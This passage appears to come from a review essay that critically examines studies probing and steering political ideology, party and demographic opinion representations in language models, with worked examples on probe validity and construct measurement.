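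The researchers wrote a prompt for each of 552 politicians, who were the members of the 2019–2021 Congress and the president. The prompt asked for a statement by the politician and began the model's reply with "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the output of every attention head at the end of that phrase. Each model has 32 layers of 32 heads, so they trained 1,024 linear probes per model, one for each head. They trained the probes on half the politicians and tested them on the other half, using rank correlation to compare the predicted order of the politicians with the real one.

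| Rank correlation | Llama-2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting scores, best linear probe | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Voting scores, best non-linear probe | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| Shuffled voting scores, linear probe | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| Slant of news outlets, average of 32 linear probes | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |
| Steering strength and slant of essays | 0.607 | 0.396 | 0.381 |

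Non-linear probes recovered the scores little or no better than a weighted sum did. The check with shuffled labels clearly showed that a probe could not fit arbitrary labels just because the heads hold so many numbers.

Most of the correlation of about 0.85 could come from separating Democrats from Republicans, rather than from placing politicians on a fine-grained scale. Suppose the two parties are the same size and no Democrat votes to the right of any Republican, which is roughly true of recent Congresses. Scoring every Democrat 0 and every Republican 1 then gives a rank correlation of 0.87 with the voting scores. Probes give each politician a different prediction, so a fairer comparison is a probe that separates the parties perfectly but orders the members of each party at random. Its correlation would be 0.75. In general, a probe that separates the parties perfectly has a correlation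 of 0.75 + 0.25w, where w is its rank correlation within each party, so a correlation of 0.85 corresponds to a w of 0.4. The models probably do distinguish moderates from radicals to some extent.

One of the group's own checks fits this reading. They replaced each voting score y with sin(10y), which jumbles the order of the politicians. No sensible political scale should follow a sine wave, yet the best probes still reached about 0.55, far above the shuffled baseline. The formula changes a Democrat's score of −0.4 to 0.76 and a Republican's score of 0.5 to −0.96, so politicians with those scores stay far apart. A probe that picked up little besides party could therefore do fairly well on both tests.

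Kim and colleagues then applied their probes, without retraining, to 400 American news outlets. The prompts had almost the same form ("[outlet] reported that"), and the labels came from Ad Fontes Media, where panels of one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning analyst rate news articles. The probes' predictions correlated with these ratings at between 0.72 and 0.80. News outlets don't vote in Congress, so the probes must rely on something more general than a memorised list of voting scores. It could still be reputation, since commentators call Fox News conservative much as they call a senator conservative, and both kinds of prompt give the model little more than a name.

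### Steering essays on nine issues

To test whether the models use these directions, Kim's group added them to the outputs of the most predictive heads while the models wrote essays about nine issues, including abortion, immigration and free speech. They varied the strength only between −30 (liberal) and 30 (conservative) because most essays became incoherent beyond that range. GPT-4o then rated the slant of 1,134 essays. On a sample of 21 essays, its ratings agreed closely with the average rating from ten people across the political spectrum.

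Stronger steering in the conservative direction correlated moderately with more conservative essays in all three models. The effect was most reliable for immigration and abortion, and weaker for free speech and trust in science. Steering could also produce a mix of opposing positions. At a strength of 20, Llama-2 wrote that people should be able to marry anyone regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman.

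In Llama-2, steering heads in the first 21 layers changed the essays (a correlation of 0.54), but steering heads in the last 11 layers had no effect (−0.02). Yet the output of one of those late heads, in layer 26, contained enough information to predict the voting scores almost as well as the best head in the model.

The group also asked Llama-2 about a nuclear energy law that Congress passed after the model's training data ended, and gave it a list of facts about the law. The model supported the law in both cases, because it would reduce emissions and help communities that pollution had harmed when steered left, and because the United States shouldn't depend on Russia and China for energy when steered right. Both answers would count as a yes in a voting score. Although the researchers had fitted the direction to voting scores, steering along it changed the model's reasons to ones a politician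 of that side might give.

### Republican and Democratic tweets

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used what politicians write instead of how they vote. The data were 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, labeled by party, and the model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. When asked which party a tweet's author belonged to, the model was right 64.4% of the time. Linear probes on the residual stream did little better than chance in the first few layers, but by layer 14 their AUC was above 0.92. At layer 18, where Tam later steered the model, the AUC was 0.945, or 0.935 on tweets the probe had not seen in training.

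The mean-difference direction at layer 18 had an AUC of only 0.715. Tam infers from the gap between this score and the probe's that party is represented in several dimensions, whereas the paper's abstract describes "a single geometric axis". Both claims go beyond the evidence, because the probe would have returned one axis in any case, and a gap like this can arise even if party is represented in only one dimension.

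Suppose the activation for each tweet consists of two numbers. The second is the tweet's formality, and the first is the formality plus 1 for a Republican or minus 1 for a Democrat. If each party's tweets have a formality of −3, 0 or 3 equally often, the mean difference between the parties is (2, 0), so scoring tweets along it uses only the first number. That number is −2, 1 or 4 for Republicans and −4, −1 or 2 for Democrats. A random Republican tweet scores higher than a random Democratic one in six of the nine possible pairs, an AUC of 0.67. A probe with weights of 1 and −1 subtracts the formality and separates the parties perfectly. The probe and the mean difference have different directions, even though changing only a tweet's party always moves its activation along the same line.

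Tam also ablated the probe's direction, with mixed results. The model then completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a bland description of the senator. But its answer about Medicare for All, a proposal for public health insurance, sounded conservative, calling it "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", while its answer about repealing Obamacare still leaned left. Tam suggests that the whole model leans left, that it represents party in more dimensions than the one removed, or that later layers rebuild the signal. The first explanation can't account for the answer about Medicare for All.

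The formality example suggests a fourth explanation, which is that ablating the probe's direction may remove only part of the information about party. In that example, ablation moves a Republican tweet from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and a Democratic one from (−1, 0) to (−0.5, −0.5). The two still differ because the probe's weights were designed to read the party, not to mark where it is stored. Yao and colleagues draw this distinction between probe weights and steering vectors. It is also hard to judge how much the ablation achieved, because the paper's table of examples compares ablation with steering but doesn't show the unaltered model's output.

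Steering along the same direction had larger effects. Across 150 prompts, Tam often got opposite conclusions from the same opening words. The model called Medicare for All "more equitable and effective" when steered left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. It attributed the second quotation to a Republican congressman, Mo Brooks, along with an estimate of the tax increase. Tam couldn't find a source for this quotation or for several others that the model attributed to real people. Most of the speakers suited the side Tam was steering towards, so the direction seems to be connected to the model's knowledge of who says what in American politics. But the model also invented a newspaper byline when Tam ablated the direction, so some of the fabrication may come from disturbing the model in any way. Adding a random direction of the same length would show how much.

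Sometimes steering had the wrong effect. Tam tested the model on adding seats to the Supreme Court, an idea that mostly Democrats have supported. When steered left, the model attributed a warning to Barack Obama, and when steered right, it explained that the change would be constitutional. Steering also affected answers to questions that weren't openly political. Asked for the best places to move to, the model suggested Austin and Portland when steered in one direction and Oklahoma City and Omaha when steered in the other.

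In a follow-up, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam gave the same model 84 unfinished sentences, such as "The Vietnam War was". Almost all scored on the Republican side of the direction, though the model's completions were balanced. Tam used a sparse autoencoder to split the average score into parts. About two-thirds was a constant that reflected where congressional tweets sit on the scale and did not depend on the prompts. The single feature that contributed most responded to numbered lists, citations and formal language, which Republicans happened to use more often in the tweets. So a high "Republican" score could just mean that the model was about to write formal or structured text, much as formality contaminates the mean difference in the example.

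The follow-up also compared the model with its base version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions and behave well. Tam steered with individual features and, for comparison, with the whole direction. A feature for attacks on President Biden led the base version to call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the instruction-trained version gave a neutral description. The later training may have weakened the causal link between partisan features and output, but Tam's conclusion that it cut the link is too strong. The earlier study had steered the instruction-trained model quite successfully, and at the same strength the anti-Biden feature moved the party score only about an eighth as far as the full direction did.

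### One axis or four?

France's National Front, which commentators usually place on the far right, has supported economic policies associated with the left. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, use this example to argue that a single axis mixes several concepts. (This is a different group from the one that studied clinical notes.) They replaced the single axis with four, which they adapted from an online political quiz called 8values:

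| Axis | Left | Right | Some of the topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market | Taxes, banking |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation | Immigration, foreign policy |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority | Guns, abortion, free speech |
| Social | Progress | Tradition | Religion, education |

The researchers had GPT-4o write a left-wing and a right-wing statement about each of 970 news headlines, using the two ends of the relevant axis. They then learned a separate direction for each axis in eight open models. Linear probes classified new statements of the same kind with an average accuracy of 92 to 96%, depending on the model, compared with 64 to 92% for mean differences.

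A single probe trained on all the statements together, labelled only "left" or "right", also did well on statements like those it was trained on. It was less accurate on statements from other sources, and the four separate probes did better there. This is decent evidence that a single direction leaves out some information. But some of the new statements came from the 8values quiz, which also supplied the four axes, so the four probes had an advantage.

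The group's most striking example of mixed concepts is in an early layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, where the direction for economic equality (left) had a correlation of 0.85 with the direction for civil authority (right). By layer 28, the correlation was −0.17. The researchers conclude that the model mixes the two concepts in early layers and separates them in later ones. However, each direction is the largest pattern of variation in the differences between paired statements, and that pattern need not be political. For example, if right-wing statements about liberty and left-wing statements about markets are both longer than their partners, the two directions could line up for that reason alone.

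Using four axes instead of one still imposes the researchers' choices. The civil axis includes guns and counts liberty as left. A statement supporting free gun ownership would presumably count as left-wing on this axis, yet American politicians who vote that way mostly get conservative DW-NOMINATE scores. The two studies would therefore label the same statement in opposite ways. If "left" is an essentially contested concept, neither label is necessarily wrong, but a probe will learn whichever one it is trained on.

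As with the cues for race, each of the four directions might still combine a shared left–right component with a part of its own. Xia, Tang and Li (2026), in *Ideology as a Problem*, examined tweets that people had labelled left, centre or right on twelve separate issues. For the two issues they plotted, the economy and globalisation, left, centre and right appeared roughly in that order along the main direction of variation. They found this direction without using the labels, so the order can't come from fitting to them. But they plotted each issue separately, so the plots don't show whether the directions for the two issues point the same way.

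Steering could test this more directly, since economic and social directions should affect different answers. *Steering Towards Fairness* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) computed separate vectors for economic and social views from the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements with an economic and a social axis. Steering with vectors combined from several layers cut the paper's measure of social bias by half and its measure of economic bias by less than 5%. Steering with vectors from one layer at a time cut economic bias by up to 30% but hardly changed social bias. The result depended so much on the method that it is weak evidence of how the models store the two kinds of view. The measure was also crude. It counted words such as "equality" and "free market", so an answer that argued fiercely for privatisation without using any listed word would have counted as unbiased.

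### Other languages and party systems

A direction learned from American politics might measure left and right in general, or it might measure how American a politician sounds. Kim and colleagues tested their Llama-2 probes on 411 parties from around the world, using left–right scores based on the parties' manifestos. The overall rank correlation was 0.53, compared with 0.87 for American politicians. It was between 0.85 and 0.92 in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, but negative in some other countries.

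The worldwide correlation may understate how well the probes order parties within each country. If every Norwegian party scored a little too far left and every Australian party a little too far right, it would fall even if the order within each country were perfect. Such offsets can't explain the negative correlations within some countries, although some of these may be noise, since many countries have only a few parties. The four countries Kim's group name for their high correlations are all mainly English-speaking. Their politics may be organised more like America's, or Llama-2's training text, which was mostly English, may have contained more about their parties.

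A left–right direction fitted to English text has some effect in other languages. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) fitted a liberal–conservative direction to English statements in Llama 3.1 8B. They added it to a quarter of the model's attention heads while the model answered the Political Compass Test in five languages. The answers moved the intended way in English, and the researchers also report shifts in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

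The model also gave many more unusable replies in some of these languages. In Turkish, steering towards the liberal side raised the average number from less than 1 to about 33, more than half the test. In Romanian, steering towards the conservative side raised it from about 3 to 26, while in Slovenian it barely rose at the same strength. Position on the compass depends on the answers the model gives, so a shift in Turkish may partly reflect which questions it stopped answering. Fitting a new direction in each language isn't a complete solution either. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) reports that such directions reduced political bias unevenly, mainly in Asian languages with little training data.

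Since the compass has two axes, it can also show whether economic and social views move together. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) found that they do when prompts give a model a political framing, but says of its results, "None of this is diagnostic." A single left–right direction in the model could explain the finding, but so could two directions if the model had learned that most people's views on the two go together.

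Describing party positions in many European countries takes more than one axis. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) collected thousands of votes by Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parties. It also used expert ratings of each party on an economic axis and a cultural one, which runs from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. A regression from votes to ratings recovered at least 81% of the variation on both axes. The researchers then had language models vote on the same motions and used the regression to place the models among the parties.

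On Dutch motions, the models were close to the progressive parties on economics. But they scored about 5 or 6 on the cultural axis, where most of those parties scored 1 or 2, which put the models nearer to moderate Christian parties. A single left–right score would have hidden this difference. A model that voted more or less at random would also tend to land near the middle, so the cultural scores don't necessarily mean that the models have moderate cultural views. The study examined only the models' votes, so it doesn't show whether they have separate internal directions for economics and culture. But it covers parties whose economic and cultural positions often differ, which is the kind of data needed to find out.

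### Do votes, party and content give the same direction?

Kim's group fitted their direction to voting records, Tam to party membership, and Hu's group to the content of statements. All three call the result political, but they used different models and, in Kim's case, a different kind of activation, so one can't compare the directions by measuring the angle between them. Tam acknowledges that the party direction is just whatever separates Republican from Democratic tweets, and leaves the relation between party and ideology to later work.

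Some indirect evidence suggests that the directions overlap. When Kim and colleagues ran their voting probes on essays the models had written, the probes scored a passage on the benefits of immigration as liberal and one that called abortion "the intentional termination of a human life" as conservative. A probe that responded only to politicians' names couldn't have done this. The researchers present these as examples, though, and leave a systematic test for later.

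In the master's thesis *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2026) steered models along the voting direction, which was fitted to how politicians vote, and asked them whether short political statements were biased towards the liberal or the conservative side. Steering Llama-2 to the left made it call more statements conservative, as if the point it treated as the centre had moved left too. Qwen-2.5 did the same when Zhang steered 32 heads. Llama-3.1 was inconsistent, and with 8 or 64 heads it did the opposite. Steering had little effect on how the models said they would vote. When Zhang told them to answer as a liberal, they chose Joe Biden over Donald Trump however hard Zhang steered them. When Zhang told Llama-2 to answer as a conservative, steering it to the right made it more likely to choose Biden.

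Zhang also applied the method to official portraits of 550 members of Congress, using a model that accepts images. A portrait's average score correlated at 0.54 with the member's voting score. Zhang argues that the model places a politician's identity, party, ideology and appearance on one shared dimension, but notes that it may have recognised some of the faces. Most women and nearly all Black members of that Congress were Democrats, so a direction that responded partly to gender or race would also correlate with voting scores. The names in Kim's prompts also carry some information about gender and race. A "political" direction fitted to members of Congress could therefore lean towards gender and race, just as the gender direction leaned towards engineering in the six-sentence example.

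A proper comparison would fit all three directions in the same model, at the same layer, and test them on cases where the labels disagree. Researchers could take a conservative argument about taxes and attribute it first to a well-known Democrat, then to a well-known Republican. Changing the name should change the score on the party direction but not on the content direction. The effect on the voting-record direction is harder to predict, because party leaders press members to vote together, so voting scores reflect both party and content. Zhang suggests a similar test: fit a direction to party manifestos and see whether it can identify the party of American politicians.

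### Is politics one-dimensional, or only the labels?

A model may have one political axis because American politics really is organised along one line. Kim and colleagues cite research on partisan sorting, including a book by Matthew Levendusky, which argues that Americans' policy views have become more closely aligned with their party. If someone's view on abortion is a good guide to their views on taxes and the climate, a model can predict a lot of text with one political dimension.

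The single axis could instead come from the labels, since a probe trained on one voting score or on two parties can only find one direction. Something in these models does correspond to American left and right, because the probes worked less well with shuffled scores than with real ones, and they transferred to news outlets. But we can't tell from either result whether it is the only political dimension or one of several.

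Sorting makes this difficult to settle with American politicians alone. If almost everyone who is left-wing on economics is also left-wing on culture, a probe trained on either will predict both, whether the model stores them together or separately. The labels are enough to explain why these studies report one dimension, and sorting helps to explain why that dimension predicts so much. Kim and colleagues expect a line to work less well in less polarised countries, and suggest that a shape with three or more corners might fit better there.

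Researchers could easily start with the second dimension of DW-NOMINATE, training probes on it with the same prompts. Testing politicians with mixed views would be more informative. Suppose a researcher fits an economic direction to statements about taxes and pensions, then asks a model for a statement on pensions by a politician who wants higher pensions and much less immigration. If the model has merged economics and culture into one axis, the politician's views on immigration should shift the economic score to the right, even though the statement is only about pensions.

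## What does a successful probe show?

A probe that predicts a politician's party from a model's activations may do well because of information in the activations or because of what the probe learned in its own training. Even if the information comes from the activations, the probe may be detecting something that usually accompanies the label, and the label may be a poor measure of the category the probe is named after.

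### Probes that memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to estimate how much a probe contributes by itself. They trained probes to identify the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A probe can do well at this by learning a list, since "dog" is nearly always a noun. So Hewitt and Liang also gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might count as an adverb throughout. No language model could have learned these labels from text, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They called this a control task and defined a probe's selectivity as

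selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

A non-linear probe with 1,000 hidden units, the intermediate numbers it computes from the activation, was only a tenth of a point more accurate on the real task than a linear probe, but it could also memorise almost any labels. Linear probes are safer, though even the linear one memorised a great deal, scoring 71% on arbitrary labels. Selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on arbitrary labels, can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second.

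One way to check a gender probe is to assign each noun a random gender and keep it fixed, so that "queen" might always count as male and "uncle" as female. If a probe learned these labels nearly as well as the real ones, we would learn little about the model from its success on the real ones. Belinkov's review, *Probing Classifiers*, describes another check, which is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. Probes can decode a surprising amount from such networks. A probe could probably still tell "he" from "she" in an untrained network, so this comparison is especially important for near-perfect scores on gender labels that come from pronouns.

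*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that control tasks don't isolate the probe's contribution, because the random labels are assigned by word and the activations contain information about which word is present. The paper's own method, which turns the probing task into a prompt, scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech tags, about 20 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective method tested by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to suspect that the probe learned the task itself, but doesn't prove it.

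Control tasks also suit words better than sentences, as Belinkov points out, but a user's race or a speaker's ideology is rarely a property of one word. A recent solution is to identify a feature that a probe could use as a shortcut, then shuffle labels only among examples that share that feature. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether activations copied from a model's written-out reasoning would lead it to the right answer. Copying from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, with an average gap in AUC of 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model.

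Probes for ideology could be tested the same way. Kim and colleagues shuffled their voting scores across all politicians, and probes trained on the real scores achieved a correlation about 0.7 higher than probes trained on the shuffled ones. If they had shuffled the scores only within each party, a control probe could still have learned to separate the parties. Separating the parties is enough to give a correlation of about 0.75, which would have reduced the gap to about 0.1.

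### Features that go with the label

A probe that predicts gender from occupation would look selective, because it would learn the real labels easily, without needing to memorise them, and random labels badly. High selectivity is therefore weaker evidence than Barez and colleagues suggest when they say it indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe may give weight to occupation even when gender alone would predict every label correctly. Their result has four main conditions, stated here for gender and occupation:

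1. The activations divide cleanly into gender features and occupation features, and training the probe doesn't change them.
2. The gender features alone can separate the two labels perfectly with a linear boundary.
3. Among the examples closest to the boundary of the best gender-only probe, the occupation features also separate the labels.
4. Training finds the boundary with the widest margin, meaning that its distance from the nearest examples is as large as possible. (The proof also assumes that the activations are centred on zero.)

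The probe then always gives some weight to occupation. To see why, suppose that writers mark gender more strongly when someone's occupation is unexpected, as in "male nurse". A researcher has one sentence of each kind, with these activations:

| Sentence | Activation (gender, occupation) | Distance from gender-only boundary | Distance from widest-margin boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male engineer | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.34 |
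| Male nurse | (2, −1) | 2 | 1.34 |
| Female engineer | (−2, 1) | 2 | 1.34 |
| Female nurse | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.34 |

The sign of the gender coordinate classifies every sentence correctly. The two sentences nearest the boundary are about a male engineer and a female nurse, so occupation also distinguishes them. Tilting the probe's direction from (1, 0) to (2, 1) moves the boundary away from both. The boundary moves closer to the other two sentences, but they are far enough away to stay correctly classified. The probe now gives occupation half as much weight as gender, without any gain in accuracy on these sentences. This weight can cause errors on new ones. A sentence about a female engineer whose gender is weakly marked, at (−0.4, 1), scores 2 × (−0.4) + 1 = 0.2, so the probe classes her as a man.

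In this example half of the engineers are women, so balancing the data wouldn't have helped. Training on engineers alone would, because the probe could then find only the gender coordinate. Kumar and colleagues use such a "clean" probe as a yardstick. They take the examples that go against the usual pattern, such as male nurses and female engineers, and define a spuriousness score,

|1 − A/A\*|,

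where A is the ordinary probe's accuracy on those examples and A\* is the clean probe's. If the ordinary probe got 60% of them right and the clean one 90%, the score would be 1/3.

The theorem shows that the weight on occupation isn't zero, but it may be small. The theorem's conditions are also idealised. Logistic regression, a common kind of linear probe, approaches the widest margin only if training continues indefinitely, and researchers usually stop earlier or penalise large weights. Kumar and colleagues still found signs of contaminated probes in their experiments, including some on tweets labelled by the author's gender or race, which didn't impose these conditions.

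In more recent work on social categories, probes have picked up other features for reasons that don't depend on a subtle effect of margins. A probe trained on clinical notes associated White patients with the Kremlin, and Tam's party direction responded to numbered lists. Hu and colleagues replaced the left–right axis with four axes partly to avoid such mixtures. None of these studies was designed to test the theorem, but they suggest that correlated features are a common problem for probes.

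### Accurate about what?

Even a probe that avoids these problems is only as good as its labels. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) call the concept that a researcher wants to measure a "construct". They trace many of the harms that computer systems do to mismatches between a construct and its operationalisation.

In their clearest example, American hospitals wanted to offer extra help to the patients who needed it most, and used models' predictions of each patient's future costs as a stand-in for need. Only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. Black patients had cost less than White patients with the same needs, because costs also depend on access to care. The model could have predicted costs perfectly and still have been a bad measure of need. Similarly, a probe could predict voting scores perfectly and still be a bad measure of politicians' convictions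 if some of them vote with their party against their own views.

*Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) describes construct validity as how closely differences in scores correspond to differences in what one wants to measure. Reliability is whether repeating the measurement gives the same result. The distinction affects what to do with a failed measure. If a probe for women's writing turns out to detect hedging, it has poor validity as a measure of gender but may be a good measure of hedging. If its scores change whenever someone rewords the prompt, it is unreliable, but the problem may lie in the execution rather than the idea.

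Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, which they treat as matters of degree. The table applies them to a race probe trained on users who state their race.

| Aspect | Question for the researcher | A check on the race probe |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | Do users who say they are Black get higher scores? |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Self-description is only one of Mills's seven criteria |
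| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other good measures? | Do surnames and dialects give similar scores? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up other constructs? | Do scores change when only the user's class changes? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that went into neither the labels nor the inputs? | Does it predict how users describe being treated? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people already know about the construct? | Does it reproduce known differences between groups? |
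| Consequential validity | What happens if people use it? | Who loses if a company adapts its advice to the score? |

Most probing studies report results like the one in the first row. Tonneau and colleagues found that names, labels and dialect shift a model's answers differently, a result that belongs in the third row.

A measure has discriminant validity if it correlates with other constructs only as far as the constructs themselves are related. Jacobs and Wallach note that socioeconomic status and race are closely related in the United States, so a measure of status that didn't correlate with race would be suspect. This makes it harder to say what a clean probe is. If subordinate social position is part of being a woman, as Haslanger's definition says, some of what looks like contamination in a gender probe is part of the concept. Kumar's theorem can't be used to decide what belongs to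 the concept, because it starts from activations that are already divided into gender and everything else.

Jacobs and Wallach also discuss essentially contested constructs, with fairness as their main case. They argue that debates over mathematical definitions of fairness are really debates about what fairness is, and ultimately about values. They recommend that researchers say which understanding of a construct they are measuring. This applies to race too. A probe trained on how people describe their own race and one trained on how strangers classify them could both be valid measures of those things, and comparing their accuracy wouldn't show which of them measures race.

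Agreement between measures is also weak evidence if they share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a score for the risk of reoffending that counts arrests as crimes, which would agree closely with other scores that do the same. Labels from language models carry a similar risk. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to models that judge other models' outputs. Political probes often depend on such judgements or on model-written statements.

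In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) studied where three models represent 14 personas, including a political liberal and a political conservative. A language model wrote the statements for each persona and labelled them as matching it or not. One statement labelled as not matching the liberal was "Women should be subservient to men." The conservative set contains no such statement. Subtracting the average activation for the non-matching statements from the average for the matching ones would give a direction that someone could easily call "liberal", but its other end would represent things that liberals reject, which isn't the same as conservatism. Cintas and colleagues warn that their labels record whether a behaviour is present, not a position on an axis.

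Belinkov cites a study that, like Bamman and colleagues' work on Twitter users, tried not to fix the categories in advance. Its probe learned its own clusters. Some were familiar distinctions, such as whether a word refers to a person, and others were categories that linguists don't usually annotate.

### Reading group opinions from activations

Surveys offer labels that come from people rather than models. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) introduced OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with the answers that different groups of Americans gave. The paper prompted models to answer as a member of a group by giving the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, describing it in a short biography, or asking the model to pretend to be a member. It then compared the model's probabilities for the options with the group's real answers.

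In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang trained probes on activations to predict how 22 groups answered such questions. The probes' predictions were 52 to 66% closer to the human answers than the model's own output was. The probes did about as well as retraining the model on survey data, and they used nearly 300 times less computation. The information appeared in the middle layers, and the researchers traced its loss to the last step, which converts the final activation into word probabilities.

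How much a probe outperforms the model's own answer depends partly on which output the researcher counts as that answer. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) found that a model's probabilities for the answer letters can favour one option while the percentages it states when asked favour another.

The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on survey answers. Suppose three groups agree with a statement at rates of 60%, 65% and 70%, and a model predicts 30% for each. A probe that predicts 65% for each is much closer to the truth, even though it has learned only how Americans answer overall, not how the groups differ. Better predictions for each group therefore don't show that the activations distinguish the groups well.

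### A map of 169 groups

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) distinguishes three properties that are easy to confuse. Opinions are readable if a probe can predict them from activations. Groups are faithfully arranged if those that answer alike also have similar activations. The model uses this information if changing it changes the model's answers.

A probe can succeed even if the distances between groups in a model's activations don't match the differences between their opinions. Suppose independents answer halfway between Democrats and Republicans, but the model's activations for the three groups are equally far apart. A probe could still predict each group's opinions perfectly, but the distances wouldn't reflect which groups agree more.

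Robbani took 169 groups from Pew's American Trends Panel, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. The attributes came in six combinations. To measure how far apart two groups are, Robbani used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least shifting of answers that would turn one group's distribution into the other's. If 50%, 30% and 20% of one group choose options 1, 2 and 3, and 30%, 30% and 40% of another do, then 20% have to move two steps, a distance of 0.4. The distance between groups i and j is the average over the questions both answered (up to 300 of them):

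D_real(i, j) = mean over q of W(p_i(q), p_j(q)).

Here p_i(q) is group i's distribution of answers to question q. Robbani then gave Mistral-7B short prompts that stated only the group, worded in four ways, and recorded its activations at 1,089 places. These were the 1,024 attention heads, 33 points along the residual stream and the 32 blocks that work on one token at a time. The distance between two groups at place ℓ is one minus the cosine of the angle between their activations. The fidelity of that place, for one combination of attributes, is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances:

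fidelity(ℓ) = Spearman correlation of D_real(i, j) and D_ℓ(i, j) over all pairs i < j.

A fidelity of 1 would mean that the model ranks the pairs of groups from most to least alike in the same order as the survey. The model could produce this ranking without representing any attribute as a single direction.

Some of the 1,024 heads will match the survey by luck. When Robbani shuffled the groups, the best head could still reach 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the attributes. To correct for this, Robbani chose the head on three wordings of the prompt and scored it on the fourth, and separately chose it on half of the groups and scored it on the rest. The ranges below come from these two corrections.

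| Attributes | Mistral, best head, uncorrected | Mistral, corrected | Qwen3, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.59–0.63 | 0.49 |
| Education and income | 0.68 | 0.58–0.63 | 0.58 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.56 |
| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.41–0.52 | 0.37 |
| Race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.30–0.41 | 0.38 |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.21–0.32 | 0.29 |

These correlations are respectable for a model that nobody trained to match surveys. Qwen3-8B, from a different model family, shows a broadly similar pattern (last column), although its result for race and religion wasn't statistically significant. Two further models, built from Qwen3 to simulate people, scored much the same even after extra training on ten billion tokens of data about human behaviour.

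Each score covers two attributes at once, which makes the results for race hard to interpret. Democrats and Republicans disagree about so much that a head encoding only party could score fairly well on race and party combined. Comparing racial groups within the same party would show whether race adds anything. The low score for race and religion, where neither party nor ideology can help, suggests that race may not add much.

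The prompts for different groups also differ in only a few words, so the arrangement might just reflect which words are similar. "High school" and "college" are related words, and people with those levels of education may also have related opinions. Robbani measured word similarity with a small separate language model. Word similarity alone had correlations of 0.21 to 0.64 with the survey distances. Robbani then calculated how well head 16 in layer 11 of Mistral matched the survey after controlling for word similarity.

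| Attributes | Head 16, group only | After allowing for word similarity | With a survey question in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Education and income | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Race and party | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Race and ideology | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Race and religion | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.49 |

Word similarity explains much of the result for education and income, but little of the results involving party. The remaining correlation for race and religion narrowly missed statistical significance. Robbani used only one measure of word similarity, and a better one might explain more.

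Before this adjustment, the same head scored well above chance on all six combinations, though Robbani first noticed it because it was repeatedly among the best-scoring heads. In Qwen3, a head in layer 33 played a similar role.

The table's last column most undermines the idea that the model has a stable map of American society. When the prompt also contained a survey question, the match fell sharply for every combination except race and religion, which went from the worst match to the best. So the scores of 0.6 apply when the model reads only a description of someone, and much of that arrangement is gone by the time it has to answer.

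Robbani also tested whether a probe could extract more from these activations than the model puts into its answers. The probe predicted the answers of a group it hadn't seen, after training on the other groups' answers to the same questions. For age and party, these were the average distances from the real answers:

| Prediction | Distance from the survey (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 0.300 |
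| Probe on the activations | 0.211 |
| Average of the other groups' real answers | 0.133 |

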